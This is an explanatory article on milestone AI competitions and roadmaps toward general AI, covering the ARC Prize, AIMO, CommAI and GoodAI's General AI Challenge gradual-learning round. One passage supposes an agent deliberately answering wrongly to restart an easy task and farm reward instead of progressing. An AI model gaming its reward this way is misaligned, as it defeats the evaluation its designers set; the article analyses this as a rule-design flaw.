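# Milestone challenge series as a way of tracking progress toward general AI

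## What is a milestone challenge series, and what is it for?

A milestone challenge series is a planned sequence of artificial intelligence (AI) competitions in which each stage tests an ability, or a level of difficulty, that the organisers regard as a step toward general AI. The organisers publish the rules and some practice tasks, teams submit programs, and prizes go mostly to the programs that do best on tasks the teams have not seen. Examples include the General AI Challenge, which the Prague company GoodAI opened in February 2017, and the ARC Prize, an annual contest that the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop and the AI researcher François Chollet started in 2024. Some staged contests have narrower goals, such as the prize races for driverless vehicles held by DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department.

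General AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is AI that can learn and perform about as wide a range of tasks as a person can. *General AI Challenge Round One* (Feyereisl, Nikl and colleagues, 2017) describes its counterpart, narrow AI, as systems that engineers design, train and tune for a single task or a few closely related ones. A program that can only play chess is narrow, however well it plays, while one that could learn chess, bookkeeping and a foreign language about as readily as a person does would be general.

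Researchers agree on that much but dispute the exact definition of AGI, which affects what a contest should test. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require an AI to match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. OpenAI's charter refers to outperforming people at most economically valuable work. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), that wording leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means. A history quiz is a legitimate part of the test under the Hendrycks definition but close to worthless under the ARC definition, because a system could do well using only what it had already stored.

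### Benchmarks, competitions and their parts

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, on which anyone can compare systems at any time. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (Stolovitzky, Saez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) reduces it to a task, a metric and a means of authenticating the result. In ARC-AGI-2, for example, the task is to work out the rule behind a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. A system may submit two answers and gets credit only if one of them matches the correct grid exactly.

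A competition adds entrants, a deadline and usually prizes to a benchmark. *Towards impactful challenges* (2023) describes competitions as running for a limited time, often in several phases, and benchmarks as often never-ending. In practice the two go together, because the benchmark remains after the competition closes. ARC-AGI-2, for example, was used for the ARC Prize of 2025 and again for one track of the 2026 contest, which took entries from March to early November.

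A stage is one round, version or checkpoint of a series. For example, the opening round of the General AI Challenge lasted six months and dealt only with gradual learning, which means reusing learned skills to learn new ones faster without losing the old ones.

Nearly every serious contest relies on a hidden test set, which is a group of tasks that entrants never see. Without one, a team could build a program around the known answers, or the answers could have been in a model's training data. ARC-AGI-3, the newest ARC benchmark, consists of 135 small games without instructions. The foundation published 25 of them as a demonstration. It uses another 55 to test commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks, and keeps the remaining 55 under tighter security for the competition. Even a hidden task can reward preparation for that type of task if it closely resembles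 the public ones. *A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem* (2026) raises this problem even for contests whose organisers produce fresh test data.

A model's score can also depend heavily on its harness, the software that feeds it the task, stores its notes and passes on its actions. On a variant of one ARC-AGI-3 game, the ARC Prize Foundation found that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that outside researchers had built. On another game, the same model scored 0% both ways. Evaluators disagree about whether to give the model credit for the 97.1%. The foundation leaves such harnesses out of its official leaderboard because, it argues, they partly measure the intelligence of the people who wrote them. In the Google DeepMind paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) prefer to test the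 whole system, including its built-in tools, though they concede that this is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

A test can also be too hard or too easy to be informative. A floor effect occurs when nearly all systems score close to zero, so the scores don't show which systems are better. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, four frontier models (the strongest general-purpose models of the time) scored between 0.1% and 0.5%, too close together to rank them reliably. Saturation occurs when the best systems score so near the maximum that the differences between them are meaningless. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) give the programming test HumanEval as an example, and report saturation in nearly half of the 60 language-model benchmarks they examined. They call a benchmark stagnant, rather than saturated,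 when the leading models bunch together well below the maximum. In that case, a new kind of model may still spread the scores out again.

### Why there is no agreed halfway mark

A better choice of tasks can fix floors and ceilings. A deeper problem is that there is no accepted way to measure a system's progress toward general AI. In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) pointed out that tests of final success are fairly easy to name, such as a machine earning a university degree on the same terms as a human student. It is less clear what would count as being 50 percent of the way there.

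Researchers can propose partial tests of general AI, such as making coffee in an unfamiliar house or learning an arbitrary video game from experience alone. Goertzel and Wigmore observed that some researchers think each such test captures the central problem, while others think a narrow program could pass it by a trick. The only way to find out who is right, they wrote, is to have many people try hard for a long time. This describes a prize contest fairly well, though they were not trying to recommend one.

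They also offered a reason why the difficulty might be permanent. If general intelligence needs ten components working together, a system with eight of them might be badly impaired, and one with six might do hardly anything. If, for any particular task, some simple, specialised program also does better than the six-component system, then every intermediate test will favour a specialised program, and a team more than halfway to general AI will lose to a team that is nowhere near it. Goertzel and Wigmore called this hypothesis "tricky cognitive synergy" and acknowledged that they had not proved it.

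The strong form of the hypothesis now looks doubtful. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, on ten cognitive abilities and gave it zero for storing new long-term memories, yet it was useful for many things. The claim about specialised programs is harder to dismiss, and it is why organisers worry so much about entries built for the test.

Hendrycks and colleagues express progress toward AGI as a percentage. Each of their ten abilities counts for a tenth of the total, and 100% signifies AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. These scores are useful for comparing the two models, but they depend on which abilities were chosen, and there is no evidence that the missing 43 points will take less work than the first 57. The choice of abilities is also debatable. Burnell and colleagues also divide cognition into ten faculties, but they include social cognition and metacognition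 (knowledge of one's own thinking) and leave processing speed outside the ten, while Hendrycks and colleagues give it a tenth of the total. Burnell and colleagues propose reporting results for each faculty separately and comparing them with those of a representative sample of adults.

So anyone who designs a milestone series has to decide what counts as partial progress toward general AI, and that decision rests on a theory of intelligence that other researchers may not share. The ARC Prize Foundation is fairly explicit about this. Its benchmarks aim at the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level AGI. The foundation calls this gap a moving target by definition, so the benchmarks need new versions as AI improves.

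### Measuring, speeding up, charting a route

Organisers run these series for three purposes, usually more than one at once. They may want to use the scores to measure how capable AI has become. They may want to speed up research by attracting people and money to a neglected problem. Or they may want to identify the abilities AI still needs to become general and put them in a sensible order.

GoodAI had at least the last two in mind. In *First round of General AI Challenge just launched*, its founder, Rosa (2017), wrote that the company had identified open problems it considered key milestones, and that "outsourcing" them to outside researchers could speed up and diversify the work. ARC Prize lists as its goals for 2026 more researchers exploring new ideas, open-source progress, and a faster arrival at AGI. Measurement is not on that list, although it is the declared purpose of the benchmarks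 the contest uses. A route can also be charted without a contest, as Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) did when they published the results of their roadmap discussions in the article *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*.

A series can succeed at one of these purposes and fail at another. The ARC Prize, for example, requires entrants to publish their code and runs their programs without internet access, which rules out calling a commercial model such as GPT or Claude. These rules make sense if the aim is to encourage open research, but they also mean that the winning score doesn't show what the strongest AI can do, so the foundation has to test frontier models separately. Similarly, a round that nobody passes shows little except that no entrant can do the task yet, but the attempts may still produce methods that people use elsewhere.

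Each purpose calls for different evidence, and high scores alone are not enough for any of them. If the series is meant to measure progress, its scores should agree with other signs of general ability. If it is meant as a contest to speed up research, there should be some reason to think the work would not have happened anyway, which is hard to establish in a field that was already moving quickly. If it is meant as a route to general AI, passing the early stages should make the later ones easier for a system.

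### Ways of dividing a series into stages

When a series is staged by ability, a round focuses on one skill, as the first round of the General AI Challenge did. According to Rosa, GoodAI began with gradual learning because a system with that property can acquire further properties more efficiently. This kind of staging depends most on theory, because the organisers have to decide in advance which skills matter and which should come first.

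Staging by version needs less foresight. The organisers set a test, wait until AI beats it or comes close, and replace it with a harder one aimed at what AI still does badly. The ARC Prize has done this with ARC-AGI-1 in 2024, ARC-AGI-2 in 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 in 2026. The drawback is that nobody knows how many versions remain, so passing one does not show how much of the progress toward general AI has been made.

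A series can also be divided by date, with checkpoints within one contest. The 2026 competition on ARC-AGI-3 had checkpoints on 30 June and 30 September, with prize money for the best programs published by each date. ARC Prize (2026) explained that the purpose was to inspire new ideas and give people an incentive to develop them further. This kind of checkpoint always produces a winner, even if no one has achieved much.

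Staging by threshold means awarding a prize for reaching a fixed score or standard. The clearest example is the AIMO Prize, a $10 million fund for AI that can reason mathematically, which began in November 2023. It offered $5 million for the first AI model to reach the International Mathematical Olympiad's gold-medal standard in an approved contest, and smaller prizes for milestones along the way. The prize covers only mathematics, which is one part of general AI.

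A series can combine these methods. The ARC Prize uses versions from year to year, dates within the year, and a threshold for its largest award. GoodAI combined an ability with a pass mark. Rosa said that if no team passed the evaluation, the company would probably repeat the round, perhaps with modified rules.

### Prizes and judges

A grand prize goes only to an entrant who reaches a set threshold, while a progress prize goes to the best result so far, whatever its level. Netflix offered both in the Netflix Prize, which opened in 2006. It offered $1 million for software that predicted customers' film ratings at least 10% more accurately than its own, and $50,000 a year for the best improvement short of that. IEEE Spectrum's *Million Dollar Netflix Prize Won* calls the smaller award a milestone.

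How organisers divide the money between the two kinds of prize gives some indication of what they expect. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offered $850,000, of which only $150,000 was certain to be paid out. The other $700,000 was for a score of 100% and would carry over to the next annual contest if nobody achieved it. The first progress prize of the AIMO series also combined the two, with about $254,000 for the top five teams, subject to minimum performance, and about $794,000 for the first team to answer 47 of 50 problems correctly.

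A prize's name is not a reliable guide to what it rewards. In ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* for 2026, the $275,000 "Grand Prize" was for the best written account of a solution, and the "Bonus Prize" was for reaching a threshold of 85%.

That written account also needs a different kind of judging. Objective scoring applies a fixed rule to what a program does, so anyone with the program and the tasks should get the same result. A jury can consider things the rule doesn't capture, including an idea that does not work yet. The first round of the General AI Challenge used both methods. One prize was for the program that completed the hidden tasks in the fewest steps, and the other was for the most promising idea or design for gradual learning, with working code desirable but not required. A jury can therefore reward partial progress even when every program would score zero, but only if its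 members can recognise that progress, and people disagree about what progress toward general AI looks like.

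## How were the first milestones chosen?

General AI is too large a goal to test for directly, so the people who first drew up milestones broke it into steps that a research group could attempt. Between 2009 and 2017, three groups did this in some detail: the participants in a US workshop on AGI, a team at Facebook, and GoodAI. They disagreed about where the steps should come from and whether anyone could put them in order.

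### Borrowing the stages of childhood

The workshop took place at the University of Tennessee in October 2009, and Adams and colleagues published the resulting roadmap in 2012. They based its end goal on a standard from Nils Nilsson, an early leader of the field, who held that human-level AI would be able to automate most of the tasks people do for pay. He argued that researchers should build systems that can learn those jobs instead of writing a program for each. The starting point was harder to agree on because different approaches to AGI assume different initial abilities.

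They settled on human development from birth to adulthood. One axis of their map follows the psychologist Jean Piaget, who divided child development into four stages, from the grasping and crawling of infancy to the hypothetical reasoning of adolescence. The other follows Lev Vygotsky, who emphasised what children get from other people, including speech, help with things they can't yet do alone, and tools such as books and calculators.

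They placed "scenarios" on this map. Each scenario combines an environment with the tasks a system must do there. They counted seven, although the article has separate headings for only six: learning unfamiliar video games, attending preschool (as a robot or in a virtual world), working through a school reading curriculum, retelling stories and scenes, joining a high-school class, and making coffee in a stranger's house.

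Adams and colleagues turned scenarios into tests by listing 14 areas of human competence, such as memory, planning and social interaction, and looking for tasks that would exercise each area in each setting. One preschool task tests whether the system can track what someone else believes. Ben puts a red ball in a red box while Sam is in the room, then moves it to a blue box after Sam has left. When Sam comes back, the system has to say where Sam thinks the ball is. Adams and colleagues acknowledged that the list of competences was intuitive and that nobody could yet write a complete one.

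They deliberately did not specify an order for reaching the milestones on the map. Researchers who work on robots that develop like children usually want perception and movement to come before language, while those who build logic-based systems tend to start with language and inference, so any fixed order would favour one camp. For the same reason, they doubted that a competition could cover a whole roadmap, since its organisers would have to decide which tasks come first or count most. This is a serious objection to any challenge series organised into stages by ability.

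Adams and colleagues suggested a rough gauge of progress. A system that did well on tasks covering a quarter of the competence areas, in several scenarios, would represent interesting progress, one that covered half would represent very substantial progress, and one that covered 90 percent would be almost there. This gauge fits poorly with an argument that Goertzel, a co-author, had made with Wigmore a year earlier, that a system with most of the components of general intelligence might do hardly anything. A system could also cover many areas by bundling narrow programs and switching to the right one for each task. Adams and colleagues acknowledged this risk but answered that many of the competences involve learning, so even the bundled programs would have to be able to learn a good deal.

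### Lessons that build on one another

In *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* (2015), Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni were more willing to choose an order. They wanted a machine that learns new concepts through communication about as fast as a person with similar prior knowledge. For example, a machine that has mastered addition should be able to learn subtraction without much difficulty, as a person would.

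The plan was a kind of kindergarten in the form of a text-based computer game. The Learner is the AI system in training. The Teacher is a simple scripted program that sets tasks in English and gives rewards of 1 or -1. A second script, the Environment, runs a small grid world with walls, water and objects such as apples, and responds only to exact commands.

At first the Learner produces random characters, and the Teacher rewards it only when it happens to send the right command to the Environment. Later the command must also have the intended effect, so trying to walk through a wall gets no reward. The Teacher then begins to name actions. It has the Learner move twice, tells it that this is called "move two times", and afterwards gives only the name. A Learner that understands the idea should be able to turn left three times without much further training. To teach "find an apple", the Teacher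 needs several examples of different lengths, because a single example in which the Learner moves and looks twice could also mean "do this twice".

Mikolov and colleagues grouped these tasks into levels, and a Learner needs the skills from one level to succeed at the next. Within a level, the Learner finds its own order, since they knew of no measure of difficulty that would hold for every kind of learner. They proposed scoring systems by the number of new tasks completed in a fixed time, counting from the beginning. Final performance alone does not distinguish a system that needed a million attempts from one that needed ten.

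They also hoped to run a public competition. Developers would have access to the whole environment for a set period, and then their systems would be tested on considerably different tasks. For example, the Teacher might speak a new language, or ask a Learner that had never encountered commerce to buy and sell things.

Earlier AI systems built around toy worlds, of which Terry Winograd's Blocks World from the early 1970s is the best known, did not scale up to real problems, which is an obvious reason to doubt this plan. Mikolov and colleagues replied that the older programs depended on knowledge their creators had put in by hand, whereas their own simulation was meant to teach a machine how to learn, after which it could pick up the rest from people. That distinction is reasonable, but the plan then depends heavily on the learning ability carrying over to the real world. Mikolov's group conceded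 that a simulation might lead researchers to overrate problems that rarely come up outside it.

*Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (2019) also criticizes the roadmap for lacking concrete suggestions for some critical elements of an intelligent machine. This criticism seems fair, because Mikolov and colleagues described the lessons in detail but said they had no concrete proposal yet for building the Learner. They gave only some properties it would need, such as a long-term memory that can grow and stores both skills and facts.

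### A worked example from CommAI

Two years later much of the same team published a smaller version that others could actually run. Baroni, Joulin and colleagues (2017), in *CommAI*, set out four desiderata, or requirements, for a useful general AI:

- It should communicate in natural language, so that people can give it tasks, instructions and feedback.
- It should learn to learn, which means mastering new tasks from less data by recombining solutions to earlier ones.
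- It should need less explicit reward as time goes on, and learn from other signals such as verbal corrections.
- It should have the most general interface possible. At each time step it receives one bit and sends one bit, so nobody has to reprogram it for a new kind of task.

Baroni and colleagues saw the four desiderata as prerequisites for teaching a machine more advanced skills efficiently. They did not claim that a machine meeting all four would be fully intelligent.

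The sample tasks, called CommAI-mini, are about patterns of letters. In most of them, the environment describes a pattern and shows a string, and the learner has to answer "true" if the string fits and "false" if it doesn't. For example, if the description is "AB and CF", the string ABCFABAB splits into AB, CF, AB and AB. The answer is "true" because the string contains only pieces from the description and includes each of them at least once. For the string ABABAB, the answer is "false" because CF is missing.

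This is easy for a person who can read, but a machine that starts from nothing must discover all at once that the bits form characters, that one part of the message is a rule and another is the string to check, and that "and" means every piece has to appear. The easier task sets separate these problems. In the first set, the rule is a single piece, such as AB, and the learner only has to check that the string consists of AB repeated. The second set has rules such as "AB or CD", so the learner must remember several pieces and accept a string made of any of them. The third set has rules such as "AB and CF", and the only new thing to learn is to check that the string uses all the pieces. The letters change every time, so remembering old answers doesn't help.

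The fourth set adds "not", and in the fifth the learner must write a matching string itself. Baroni and colleagues expected that a learner able to recombine skills would complete the later sets faster after doing the earlier ones. One could check this by training two copies of a system on the third set, after training only one of them on the first two, and counting the examples each needs. The researchers reported no experiments of their own, but conjectured that the machine learning methods of the time would need astronomical numbers of examples.

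Even such clean tasks have shortcuts. In the simpler writing tasks, a learner can succeed every time by copying the first group of capital letters in the description. Baroni and colleagues noticed this and suggested asking for two different strings instead.

They preferred artificial tasks like these to existing games such as Go and StarCraft, where researchers can end up working on strategies for one game and on processing its raw input. José Hernández-Orallo, an AI researcher who advised the General AI Challenge, made a related point about tasks that involve vision in *A blogpost about how the General AI Challenge is different from other AI challenges* (2017), which Rosa published in part. A new texture on the walls can make such a task look less familiar to a system than a real change in the task would. It is then hard to tell whether the system failed to reuse a skill or failed to recognise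 the room.

### Why GoodAI put gradual learning first

GoodAI and the CommAI team were working on similar ideas and knew each other. The CommAI team organised the Machine Intelligence Workshop at NIPS (2016), a large machine-learning conference, and the workshop programme lists talks on both projects. A month earlier, Rosa and Feyereisl (2016) had set out the theory behind GoodAI's roadmap in *A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence*. They treat intelligence as a tool for searching for solutions to problems, and define a skill as anything that narrows the search or points it in a better direction.

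Their example is a newborn child who has to learn to get to the airport. She has far too many possible actions to find the way by trial and error, but the problem becomes manageable if she first learns to crawl, then walk, then open doors. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a task takes ten actions in a row, with four options each time. A learner that gets feedback only at the end faces 4<sup>10</sup>, or about a million, possible sequences. If a teacher trains the two halves separately, each half has only 4<sup>5</sup>, or 1,024, and the learner then has to join two skills it already knows. This reduction depends on the teacher knowing where to divide the task, which is why Rosa and Feyereisl wanted learning to be guided as well as gradual.

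GoodAI started with gradual learning because a system that can build on what it knows should need less effort to learn every later ability than one that has to start from scratch each time. Rosa called gradual learning an "architecture property" because it belongs to the design of the system.

This is a good argument for wanting gradual learning early, but a weaker one for requiring it first. Rosa also said that learned communication could speed up the acquisition of more advanced skills, but left it for later stages. Baroni and colleagues thought language might be a crucial part of learning to learn, because a machine that understands instructions can quickly do things it has never done before. By GoodAI's own criterion, language is therefore also a candidate for the first milestone. The order also works only if researchers can build gradual learning before the other abilities, and Rosa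 and Feyereisl described gradual learning as a very difficult problem. Gradual learning was still one of four core research areas in GoodAI's *Roadmap* for 2021/22.

They also raised the difficulty that learning in steps can bias a system toward what it already knows. A child who can walk will walk to the airport every time and may never discover a better way to travel.

The roadmap had two technical parts. The architecture part listed skills that programmers would build in, and the curriculum part listed skills the system would learn. Both lists were partially ordered, meaning some skills had to come before others but not every pair had a fixed order. GoodAI took the ordering mainly from Piaget, who was also the source of one of the 2009 workshop's axes. In an earlier preview, Rosa (2015) had left natural language, reasoning and creativity to future roadmaps, whereas the Facebook team began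 with language. Adams and colleagues had predicted this kind of disagreement.

In *Consolidating the Search for General AI*, Rosa and Feyereisl explained that researchers find a milestone in practice by defining the tasks a system should be able to do and seeing which ones it can't. Each failure becomes a research problem. Researchers may solve it by changing the system so that it can either do the task or learn it, or by giving the unchanged system better lessons.

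### An institute for comparing roadmaps

With several roadmaps in circulation, GoodAI also founded an AI Roadmap Institute to translate them into common terms and show where they agreed, where they differed and what was missing. As an example of this work, Rosa and Feyereisl compared CommAI with GoodAI's own training environment, the School for AI, which used a visual world. They suspected that using only text would make it harder to compare the difficulty of tasks, since perception offers a natural progression from simple patterns to complex ones. Hernández-Orallo, by contrast, thought that vision was what complicated things. GoodAI chose text for the first round of its challenge, partly because text made it easier for people to see why one task built on another.

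The institute was meant to be independent, but GoodAI staff ran it. Rosa was its founder and Feyereisl its executive director, and outside academics served as collaborators and advisers. The institute soon shifted its focus to safety. In May 2017 it held a workshop on how to keep general AI research from becoming a race in which developers neglect safety, and two of the three publications in GoodAI's *Proposals* are about that subject. GoodAI's *Roadmapping the AI race to help ensure safe development of AGI* (2018) maps three hypothetical scenarios for the development of AGI rather than ordering the abilities a machine needs.

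### Task, skill or property of the architecture?

The word "milestone" has different meanings in these documents. For example, if the milestone is winning at chess, AI passed it in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. But Rosa and Feyereisl counted chess as still open in 2016, because they wanted a system that learns the game by building on simpler skills it already has.

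Adams and colleagues treated a milestone as a set of tasks in a particular setting. They also listed requirements for the architecture, but their milestones are achievements such as getting through preschool, and any design that manages it counts. Mikolov and colleagues focused on skills, such as applying "three times" to any action, and used tasks to test whether the Learner had them. CommAI also has levels made of tasks, but Baroni and colleagues cared most about how quickly a system learns the next one, which is closer to a property of the system than to any single skill.

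GoodAI's roadmap is a list of skills, but Rosa and Feyereisl defined "skill" so broadly that it includes recognising faces, adding numbers and acquiring new knowledge without forgetting the old. For its first contest, GoodAI chose a milestone that was a property of an AI system's architecture.

Choosing gradual learning made the contest harder to judge. An organiser can see whether a robot has made coffee, and can test for a skill with a handful of varied tasks. Gradual learning shows up only as a change in how fast a system learns over a sequence of related tasks, so the organiser has to know how much harder each task is than the one before. Rosa and Feyereisl admitted that without a working formal theory it might be difficult to measure a task's complexity. If a program got stuck on the tenth task, it might have failed to reuse what it had learned, or the task might have been a bigger jump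 in difficulty than the task's designers thought.

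## How did the General AI Challenge test for gradual learning?

GoodAI designed the first round of its challenge to detect changes in the speed of learning by counting steps. Each entrant wrote an agent, a program that acts on what it observes, and GoodAI planned to run every agent through the same secret series of tasks. The agent that finished in the fewest steps would win. Entrants had from 15 February to 14 August 2017 to build their agents and train them on public practice tasks.

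According to GoodAI's *Gradual learning*, the company called this a warm-up round because the tasks were fairly minimal and the environment had no noise. GoodAI wanted to isolate one problem by removing everything else that could make an agent fail.

### One byte in, one byte out

The environment is a modified copy of CommAI-env, the software that Facebook's CommAI team had released for tasks such as its letter patterns. At each step the environment sends the agent a reward of -1, 0 or 1 and one byte, which has 256 possible values, enough to represent a letter, a digit or a punctuation mark. The agent replies with one byte, which the environment uses to work out the next byte and reward.

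GoodAI added a reward of -1 to the original interface, CommAI-env, and replaced single bits with bytes. CommAI-env gave rewards of only 0 or 1, according to the code repository of the General AI Challenge. The new reward lets an agent tell a wrong answer from a reply that makes no difference. Using bytes made the interface slightly less general than the CommAI team had wanted, but Feyereisl and colleagues expected it to make the agents' messages easier for people to read and the agents' problems less complex, since an agent no longer has to discover that eight bits make a character.

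The agent's input and output use the same 256 values. This is unusual in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. An agent there normally receives one kind of thing, such as a picture of a maze, and outputs another, such as a move. In the post that Rosa published, Hernández-Orallo pointed out that when the two sets match, an agent can start with basic operations such as "copy input to output" and combine them into solutions. One of the sample agents in the repository only copies its input.

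The agent gets no other information. The environment doesn't signal when an exercise ends, when a new one begins, or whether the agent passed. If a reply that has been earning rewards suddenly earns -1, the agent has to work out whether it made a mistake or the task changed. In many of the public tasks, the rule for giving rewards also changes over time, and the agent can't ask to go back to an earlier task. Feyereisl and colleagues thought this shortage of information made the round different from most other learning problems.

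### Instances, tasks and curricula

An instance is a single exercise, a task is a family of instances with the same underlying structure, and a curriculum is an ordered series of tasks. Baroni and colleagues explain that in the CommAI patterns, for example, checking for a repeated AB and checking for a repeated LK are two instances of one task. Checking for a repeated group of three letters is a different task because it takes more memory.

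Frank Buss, a programmer commenting under Rosa's launch post, described the first practice task, which was even simpler. In each instance of the task, the environment picks one character at random from an alphabet of ten, and the correct reply is always that character. It might be K in one instance and Q in the next.

Feyereisl and colleagues defined an instance as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of an agent acting with incomplete information. The agent sees only part of the environment's state, and each action affects both the reward and the probabilities of what comes next. A task is a probability distribution over such processes, and the environment draws a new instance from it each time. A curriculum is a list of tasks (T<sub>1</sub>, ..., T<sub>n</sub>) of increasing complexity. The definition allows "an arbitrary measure of complexity",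 so it doesn't specify how to establish that the tasks run from easy to hard.

The agent has to learn on three levels:

- *Within an instance*, it has to find something that works. In Buss's example, it has to find out that K is the right character.
- *Across the instances of a task*, it has to find a strategy that produces the answer quickly every time, such as trying different characters until one earns a reward and then sticking to it.
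- *From one task to the next*, it has to reuse what it knows. The next task might require a reply that depends on the character the environment has just sent, but the agent would still benefit from knowing that it should test replies and keep the ones that earn rewards.

A hypothetical example shows roughly how much an agent gains at the second level. An agent that tries all 256 bytes in random order needs about 128 attempts on average to find K. If the ten characters in the alphabet stay the same from one instance to the next, an agent that has noticed this needs only five or six. That is a large improvement, but it happens within one task. GoodAI was looking for the third level, where experience with some tasks speeds up the learning of another.

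### How an agent moves through the curriculum

Feyereisl and colleagues wrote the rules of progress as two algorithms, one for a single instance and one for the whole curriculum. The first works like this:

1. The environment and the agent exchange bytes, and a counter records each step.
2. A reward of 1 adds one to the agent's run of correct answers. A reward of -1 sets the run back to zero, and a reward of 0 leaves it as it was.
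3. The instance ends when the run reaches a required length or when the agent reaches the hard limit on steps.

There is also an earlier, soft limit. An agent solves the instance if it completes its run before this limit. An agent that is still trying after the soft limit can no longer pass, but it can keep exploring until the hard limit and may learn something useful for the next attempt. The hard limit is for agents that get stuck, since they cannot ask for a different exercise.

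In the code repository, the required run is ten correct answers by default, and the limits are counted in questions instead of steps. Once the agent has received enough information in an instance to work out the answers, it has 10 × (1 + 4) = 50 questions to produce this run. If it had received 20 questions before that point (the 20 is invented, the other values are default settings), the soft limit would fall at question 70 and the hard limit at question 70 × (1 + 1) = 140.

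The second algorithm takes the tasks in order. It draws an instance of the current task, runs the first algorithm on it, and adds the steps to the agent's total whether or not the agent succeeded. It repeats this until the agent has solved a set number of instances in a row, then moves on to the next task. The total after the last task is the agent's score.

Requiring both a run of correct answers and a run of solved instances helps exclude agents that would pass a single run by luck. On a task with only two possible answers, an agent that guesses at random has about a 2% chance of getting ten in a row right somewhere within 50 questions, so it would probably pass at least one of a hundred or so instances. The chance that it passes three particular instances in a row is less than 1 in 100,000.

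Maximising reward, the usual goal in reinforcement learning, could also keep an agent from progressing under these rules. An agent that had mastered an easy task could answer nine questions correctly, get the tenth wrong on purpose and start again, earning a net eight points for every ten questions without ever facing a harder task. Feyereisl and colleagues described maximising reward as neither sufficient nor desired. They wanted an agent to find an acceptable solution and move on, and left entrants to work out whether an ordinary reward function could express that goal.

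To be ranked, an agent had to complete the entire evaluation curriculum within 24 hours on hardware that GoodAI specified. The ranked agent with the smallest total would win. The total measures how much experience an agent needs, but not how much computing it does between one byte and the next. Rosa had listed lower use of computing resources among the marks of a better agent, but the ranking reflects this only through the 24-hour limit.

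A more serious weakness is that the ranking gives no credit for partial progress. An agent that completes nine tasks out of ten has no valid total, just like one that completes none. Agents also can't skip tasks, so one that can't solve the fourth stays there until time runs out, and nobody finds out how it would have done on the fifth. The organisers can still count the tasks each agent passed, but the formal objective picks a winner only if an agent finishes them all. *Results and Evaluation for Gradual Learning Round of the General AI Challenge* (Rosa, 2017) reports that none did.

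### Two conditions for a gradual learner

A fast finish is not proof of gradual learning, because an agent could simply be quick at learning every task separately. Feyereisl and colleagues therefore added two conditions. In slightly simplified notation, let S(T<sub>3</sub>) be the number of steps an agent needs to solve task 3 without having done tasks 1 and 2, and let S(T<sub>3</sub> | T<sub>1</sub>, T<sub>2</sub>) be the number it needs after learning both. The agent shows gradual learning if

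S(T<sub>3</sub> | T<sub>1</sub>, T<sub>2</sub>) < S(T<sub>3</sub>).

Suppose an agent needs 12,000 steps to learn task 3 from scratch, but only 4,000 if it has already learned tasks 1 and 2. The agent meets the condition, and would also meet it with 11,999 steps, because the definition sets no minimum improvement.

Feyereisl and colleagues admitted that this condition "does not ensure that gradual learning truly occurs". They considered it sufficient evidence for the weaker claim that an agent improves on later tasks after solving earlier ones. An agent might need fewer steps on task 3 because it had learned something very general, such as that only a few of the 256 bytes ever earn a reward, and not because it had reused the skills that tasks 1 and 2 were supposed to teach. One way to check would be to train another copy of the agent on two unrelated tasks first. If that copy also needed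 about 4,000 steps for task 3, the curriculum's design would have had little to do with the improvement.

The second condition concerns catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of many learning systems to lose an old skill while acquiring a new one. Here the comparison is between two attempts at an old task, one before and one after the agent has learned something new:

S(T<sub>2</sub> | T<sub>1</sub>, T<sub>2</sub>, T<sub>3</sub>) ≤ c × S(T<sub>2</sub> | T<sub>1</sub>, T<sub>2</sub>).

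The agent may take up to c times as long as before. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent that has learned tasks 1 and 2 takes 600 steps to repeat task 2, and takes 900 steps to repeat it after also learning task 3. The ratio is 1.5, so the agent fails if c is 1.2 and passes if c is 2.

The definition doesn't settle which, because it describes c only as "some constant of the agent". This makes the condition very weak, since some value of c is large enough for any agent that can eventually solve the old task again. Suppose the same agent had needed 6,000 steps to learn task 2 from scratch. With c = 10, an agent that had forgotten task 2 completely and had to relearn it would still count as having avoided forgetting. The condition would be more informative if the organisers fixed c in advance, or if they compared the 900 steps with the 6,000 needed to learn the task from scratch.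 By that comparison, the agent in the example has kept most of what it knew.

The total used to rank the agents doesn't show whether an agent meets either condition. The second algorithm only moves forward, so it doesn't return to task 2 after task 3, and it doesn't test a fresh copy of the agent on only task 3. Testing either condition therefore requires extra runs. These would have to be repeated many times to be reliable, since the environment draws the instances at random and some are harder than others.

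An agent that started on task 3 without having done tasks 1 and 2 was not necessarily learning "from scratch." GoodAI asked teams to submit agents that they had already trained, and allowed them to use other data besides the public tasks. That training might have given the agent a good deal of relevant experience, which would make the benefit of the earlier tasks look smaller.

### Practice tasks and secret tasks

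The public curriculum consisted of micro-tasks and mini-tasks. The mini-tasks came directly from the CommAI-mini set of letter patterns. Feyereisl and colleagues observed that these are simple for an educated person but "tremendously complex" for an agent that starts without that background and seldom gets a reward. GoodAI therefore identified the skills the mini-tasks require and wrote a separate micro-task for each. Buss's task with the single correct character is a micro-task. Later micro-tasks build on earlier ones, and by the end an agent capable of gradual learning should have enough skills to learn the mini-tasks in a reasonable time.

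The more advanced tasks also give feedback in the text itself. When a learner gets a CommAI pattern wrong, the environment replies with the word "wrong" and then the correct answer. A learner that can use this message learns much more from its mistake than it would from the -1 alone. Martin Poliak of GoodAI, one of Feyereisl's co-authors, wrote in the comments under Rosa's post that the company wanted an agent to discover this kind of feedback without its creators telling it where to look or what form the feedback would take.

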